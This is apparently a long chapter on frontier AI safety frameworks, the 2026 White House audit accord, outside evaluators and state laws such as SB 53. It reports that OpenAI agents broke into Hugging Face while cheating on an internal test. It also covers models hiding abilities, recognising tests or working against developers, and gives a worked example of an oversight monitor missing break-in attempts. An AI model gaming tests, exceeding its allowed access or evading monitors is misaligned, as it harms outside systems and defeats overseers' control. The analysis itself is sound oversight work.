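Two sets of voluntary commitments helped to spread the practice. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. The companies said they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would also protect unreleased weights from theft, let outsiders report flaws, and publish each model's abilities, limits and appropriate uses. The other promises concerned labels for AI-generated content, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on major social problems. None of the eight required a company to say which test results would make it hold back a model.

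Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. xAI joined in Seoul, although it had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments (Fortune, 2025).

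The companies still chose their own thresholds, and some did not say when they would halt development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it compared, but not in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI. xAI has since added a general condition that it will continue developing a model only if it considers the risks acceptable.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on topics such as how to set thresholds and test for dangerous abilities, and its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to these reports. xAI's December 2025 framework cited the Forum's red-teaming protocols as an example of good practice (xAI, 2025), but the current version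 no longer mentions them. The Forum gives companies some common methods, but it can't make a member adopt a particular threshold or delay a release.

### From a named risk to a published report

Most frameworks follow the same six steps. The company names a risk, sets a capability threshold, tests whether the model reaches it, applies safeguards, decides whether to release the model and reports what it did.

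OpenAI has the most explicit rule for choosing which risks to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. The rule keeps the list short, but it can exclude a serious danger because nobody knows how to measure it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it adopted the rule in April 2025.

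A threshold describes how much ability is too much. The first weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A second covers models that could replace the few hundred world-leading specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

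A company has to decide which tests would show that a model has reached a risk threshold. Anthropic no longer fixes these tests in advance, because it found that its most accurate tests changed too often. It now argues from whatever evidence it has. In its current framework, xAI (2026) lists methods it may use, from question sets to studies of how much a model helps people, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year.

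Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to models above its first weapons threshold. These include classifiers (with exemptions for vetted users), payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the requirement doesn't commit the company to much.

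After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI also says that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to test the barriers.

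The release decision usually stays with senior management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk assessment and any release plans based on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that can appoint board members and has no financial stake in the company, of their decision. OpenAI's leadership takes advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

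The last step is reporting. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in addition to the system cards for individual models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on the danger that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. It also lists reasons the company might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This lets outsiders dispute a particular step, which would be much harder if the company only stated that a model was safe.

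Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. In October 2026 it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one goal nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds at least as many ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic calls such goals public targets, not hard commitments.

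### Five frameworks compared

The table uses Anthropic's version 3.4 of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's text of 30 June 2026. OpenAI's version is the oldest of these, and the company was rewriting it in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Meta column uses the company's original 2025 framework. In April 2026 Meta adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it describes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a more rigorous version that builds on the original, so some entries in the column may be out of date.

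| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta (2025 text) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks covered** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation |
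| **First biological threshold** | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (version 3.0) | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known weapons to less skilled people | No published level of ability; safeguards respond to harmful intent in a user's request |
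| **Required safeguard** | ASL-3 protections or better | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm before release | A safety case that the company accepts, plus security against theft | No release until risk falls to a moderate level; a halt to development at the critical level | Training to refuse, instructions to the model, and filters, "as appropriate" |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body | A leadership team | No named person or body |
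| **Outside review** | Compulsory only for some reports on very capable models | At OpenAI's discretion | Where required or appropriate | Outside experts help to identify threats | None required for release decisions |
| **If a rival moves first** | Does not promise to meet its own industry-wide standard alone | May adjust its requirements, under conditions | Adoption may depend on what others do (version 3.0) | No separate clause, but a rival's release can mean that Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables harm | No clause |

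Google DeepMind's April 2026 update added a stronger security standard and, in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels alongside the Critical Capability Levels that serve as its main thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports both changes but calls the new section on governance thin. It finds that the framework still depends on the company's judgement, with limited outside accountability.

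xAI's text is long on process and short on limits. It refers to "risk tiers" and acceptance criteria with a margin of safety, but gives no figure for either. Its 2025 framework did contain figures. One allowed a model to be dishonest in just under half of its answers on a benchmark called MASK, a criterion that *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised as almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The critic was probably right about the benchmark, but an outsider could at least check whether xAI had met the figure.

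The approach based on users' intent has a weakness too, because a person who wants to build a weapon can split the project into harmless-looking questions. xAI also filters dangerous topics and tries to block critical steps toward a weapon, but its framework doesn't specify how much a model must be able to help someone build one before those measures become compulsory.

### Clauses about competitors

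Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help a team design a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of requests and to share information about the threat with policymakers.

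It argues that one company's pause achieves little if others carry on, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, adds that Anthropic could always revise its key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. This fairly describes the policy's legal position, but it also means the earlier promise was weaker than many readers had assumed.

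The competitor clauses still contain two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

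As an exception to its normal rules, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add little risk given competitors' models. The report must then also describe the competition and what Anthropic has done to seek regulation.

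A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards after a competitor does is reasonable for one company, but if every developer has one, the first to relax can lower the standard for all of them. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it would still rather companies be honest about the limits of their commitments than make promises they would break.

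### How far outsiders can check

Anthropic's framework provides for more outside review than those of the other four companies. However, it requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

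METR's assessment of Anthropic's August risk report shows how outside review can help. METR received a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's text, but METR could disclose whether the removals mattered to its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

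Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, had concluded, with uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But the duty to obtain an external review depends on whether a model crosses the threshold, so it is unclear from the filing whether that duty now applies.

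In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could see problems that never reach a published report. The White House accord of September 2026 encourages other companies to take similar steps.

### One hacking result under two frameworks

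Suppose two companies each test an unreleased model and find that it can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. One company follows OpenAI's framework and the other follows Anthropic's.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model has reached the Critical level for hacking, so the company needs strong safeguards during development as well as before release. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level.

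Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the same result crosses no threshold, because the policy has none for hacking. The finding might matter indirectly, since a model that can break into computer systems has more ways to sabotage its developer's work, and the company would have to consider that when assessing the risk of sabotage. But the policy does not require the company to stop development or add a particular safeguard if the model is a skilled hacker.

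The companies could still reach similar final decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level of ability in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for the release. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking skills, although the company's scaling policy did not require this. Anthropic can also use its other policies, and its separate compliance document covers the legal definition of catastrophic risk, which includes some cyberattacks.

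The two frameworks differ in what outsiders can hold each company to. If OpenAI had released Astra with no new safeguards, critics could have cited a specific passage it had ignored. They could have called a general release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview reckless, but not a breach of the company's scaling policy.

### Why thresholds are hard to compare

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave much room for judgement, and the frameworks also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In its 2025 framework, Meta considers whether the harm is possible with existing tools.

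The starting point alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, even if everyone accepts the test result. In the invented Heron study from the chapter on guidance, 35% of novices succeeded with Heron and the internet, and 15% with the internet alone. Some of the second group may have used other companies' chatbots. Suppose only 5% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021. Heron then adds 20 percentage points by today's standard and 30 by OpenAI's. If a competing model on the market would also get novices to 35%, Heron adds nothing by Meta's standard.

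The companies' frameworks also address different harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy covers the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for new weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Both companies' thresholds are far higher than the one in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk.

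Anthropic and OpenAI both use numbers in their thresholds for automated AI research, but they set them at different rates of progress. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical level includes a generation of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled the rate of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not that part of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI would probably have to apply its lower High level, which it defines by how much a model helps its researchers.

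Even if two companies set the same threshold, one might have to stop development when a model crosses it, while the other might only have to write a report. The number of thresholds in a framework, or how low they are, is therefore a poor measure of how much the framework protects the public.

### How a company changes its own framework

A company can rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect and list the changes in a log. It doesn't have to give advance notice or get anyone else's consent. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

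OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to its safety framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as other safety decisions. xAI says only that it will review its framework periodically and that it expects significant changes as its models improve.

Companies have good reasons to keep this freedom. Tests go out of date, and an early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's July revision clarified how its threshold for automated research applies when progress holds steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as in computing power. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because it would not necessarily lead to runaway acceleration. The reasoning is sensible, but the company changed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. Anthropic still declared four months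 later that it had met the threshold.

A public change log makes revisions to a safety framework easier to judge, provided that readers look at the right document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written separately to meet the company's legal duties, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Neither is a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore drop a risk from its best-known framework while still having to manage it under another, or retain a voluntary promise that no law requires. xAI, by contrast, puts its legal and voluntary material in one document, and borrows much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI.

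## The 2026 White House accord and outside audits

Companies that write their own safety frameworks usually also judge whether they have followed them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a short pledge with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to let outsiders check some of this work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators on different terms.

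### The text of the accord

The signatories agreed to four "layers" of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full:

- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
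- An internal team: employees confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and see that problems are fixed.
- An external auditor or evaluator: an independent outsider assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
- A board committee: independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

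US public companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But the accord has no equivalent of the law that requires public companies to have their accounts audited, the common accounting rules that auditors apply, or the oversight board that inspects the auditors.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the White House commitments of July 2023.

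The accord contains no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. Business Standard adds that it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The auditors report to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish any of their findings. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, in which companies said they would publish each model's abilities and limits.

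The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the four layers law over time. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

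### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when administration officials met the six companies. The White House statement, reported by CNA (2026), gives two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

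A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will use. That could work well if the auditor can criticise the draft standards. However, neither date is a deadline for finishing an audit, so the companies could meet both before an outsider has assessed any of their controls.

### The White House task force

The officials at the December meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted in October that nothing the White House had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. The group has since negotiated the deadlines but still has no known power to penalise a company that misses them.

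The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
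- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

The charter treats industry as the main manager of AI risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways to respond under existing legal powers. It can continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to an agency.

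Clayton has said he will also consider what Congress could do, so the report might still recommend a law. But the advisory council's co-chair, David Sacks, praised the companies on the day of the signing for "accepting responsibility" for safety, so readers will have reason to check how the report treats evidence that the companies have not accepted it.

### What an AI safety audit involves

The accord does not define an audit. The fullest description comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies and promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper proposes that auditors verify a company's claims about its safety and security, and compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

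Auditing a company is broader than testing a model. An evaluator can measure a model's hacking skills through the same interface customers use, but an auditor would also examine how the company protects its weights, who can overrule the safety staff and how employees use unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, so an audit limited to products on sale could have missed the problem.

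Auditors need confidential information for this work, including training records, the model's internals, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. The paper suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. When METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic supplied all three, so the review depended partly on the company's honesty.

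Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit depends on trusting the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller look at the whole organisation. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

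An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once any of those assumptions no longer holds.

Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a weapon, and the filter does so, an auditor could honestly report that it works even if a slightly reworded request gets through. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. The minimum standards due in January could help if the six companies publish common ones, but the White House statement refers only to "internal" standards.

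### A working control and a safe model

Even with a good criterion, showing that a control exists and works is much easier than showing that a model is safe. For example, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a month might have a monitor meant to stop any agent that tries to break into an outside system.

The auditor first checks the logs and finds that the monitor covered every task, so the control exists. The auditor then plants 200 break-in attempts, and the monitor stops 180 of them, or 90%. If agents attempt a real break-in once in every 100,000 tasks, they will make about ten attempts a month, and the monitor will miss about one.

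The company then switches to a new model that makes such attempts ten times as often, or about 100 times a month. The monitor still catches 90% of them, so the audit's finding about the control remains true, but about ten break-ins a month now succeed instead of one. That number could be higher still if the new model disguises its attempts better than the auditor did.

To judge the model's safety, the auditor would have to predict how often it will misbehave in untested situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says test results are very hard to generalize beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that the results become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of agents.

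Checking controls is still worthwhile because a company may not know that its monitor skips some tasks, and an auditor with access to the logs can find this out with near certainty. But a favourable audit under the accord would support only a fairly narrow statement about the company's controls, and it would be a mistake to advertise it as proof that the company's models are safe.

### Who pays and who chooses

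Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Accenture may still do careful work, but a harsh finding could damage a partnership that earns it money.

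A non-profit can avoid this if it has other funding. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Few evaluators could raise so much, and a system that depends on donors may not last. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model".

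AVERI's paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Under its proposal, a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess OpenAI, so some contributors would be subject to the rules they propose.

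The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Because companies would no longer choose their auditors, the auditors would have much less reason to please them.

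The fee scheme is opt-in, however, so a company that feared a tough auditor could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer accredited private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, although a president would find it harder to influence many separate audits than a single government test.

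State law may settle some of these questions first. California has created a process to validate AI auditors, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Some proposals in Congress would license private verification organizations.

### The evaluators already at work

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

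OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

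Apollo's task is unusually well defined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single well-documented counterexample could disprove the third claim, so that claim is better suited to an audit than a general assurance of safety.

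The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. Some of the details come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Six people for four months |
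| **Talking to employees** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague in the same field | OpenAI approves the employees in advance; Apollo must involve the company before substantive talks with others |
| **What the company can withhold** | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it cannot technically provide, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
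| **Publication** | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories set in advance | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Objecting to removals** | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Apollo's terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.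 If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an assessor, which makes limits on conversations matter more. OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

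Qualified auditors are also very scarce. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and all six signatories are supposed to have an auditor by the end of December. If demand grows faster than the number of experts, companies may hire general consulting firms that can check procedures but cannot tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

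### The dispute over the accord

Zuckerberg argues that the public can have more confidence in the technology now that the leaders of every major American lab have accepted controls and several layers of review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* that the people at the labs have to accept responsibility. A practical reason for this is that they know their systems best and can change a control overnight. The administration also fears that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Clayton argues that the US can manage the risks better if it leads in AI.

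The accord may also have produced some early results. OpenAI had contracts with four evaluators within seven weeks of signing the accord, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law and an agency could have enforced it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised embedded evaluators before the accord, after a summer of embarrassing incidents. A better test of the accord's influence will be whether companies that had made no such promise give an auditor serious access.

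*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics think technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, and her institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers.

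The accord's main weakness, as critics point out, is that a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can keep them private, replace the auditor and still meet the terms it signed. Compulsory audits could fix this and would also cover developers that have not signed, but they would be of little use without published criteria and many more qualified auditors.

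## How a voluntary promise becomes legally enforceable

The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking it, but a company that breaks a safety promise can still be taken to court. California has made some promises binding by statute. Other cases could rest on a promise that misled customers or investors, formed part of a contract, or helps to show that a developer was careless when its model hurt someone. These routes differ in who can bring a case, what they must prove and how much the company could lose.

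### The three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most direct way to make a voluntary promise enforceable. According to the text in AGORA, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, even though it chose most of the contents.

The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. But the bill prescribes no particular standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so even a weak explanation can comply with the law.

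SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This defence does not apply to the duty to follow the framework.

The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers originally proposed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also added the good-faith defence and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Even the smallest company with the full set of duties takes in about $1.4 million a day ($500 million divided by 365), so a single fine is a weak deterrent.

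New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three statutes, and Carahsoft lists the Illinois deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
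|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, under definitions close to California's |
| **Main publications** | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model |
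| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Compulsory outside audit** | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
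| **Enforcement** | Attorney General | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

New York's new office can write rules, so it may be able to make the duties more precise without another vote by the legislature. Large developers will also have to file an ownership statement and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. As in California, lawmakers reduced the penalties before the law was final. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

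Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The auditor must be independent, free of financial conflicts and experienced in frontier model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. These conditions could rule out a firm such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

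Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The White House accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. Both audits mostly measure a company against its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could get an excellent report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

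### SB 53 in its first year

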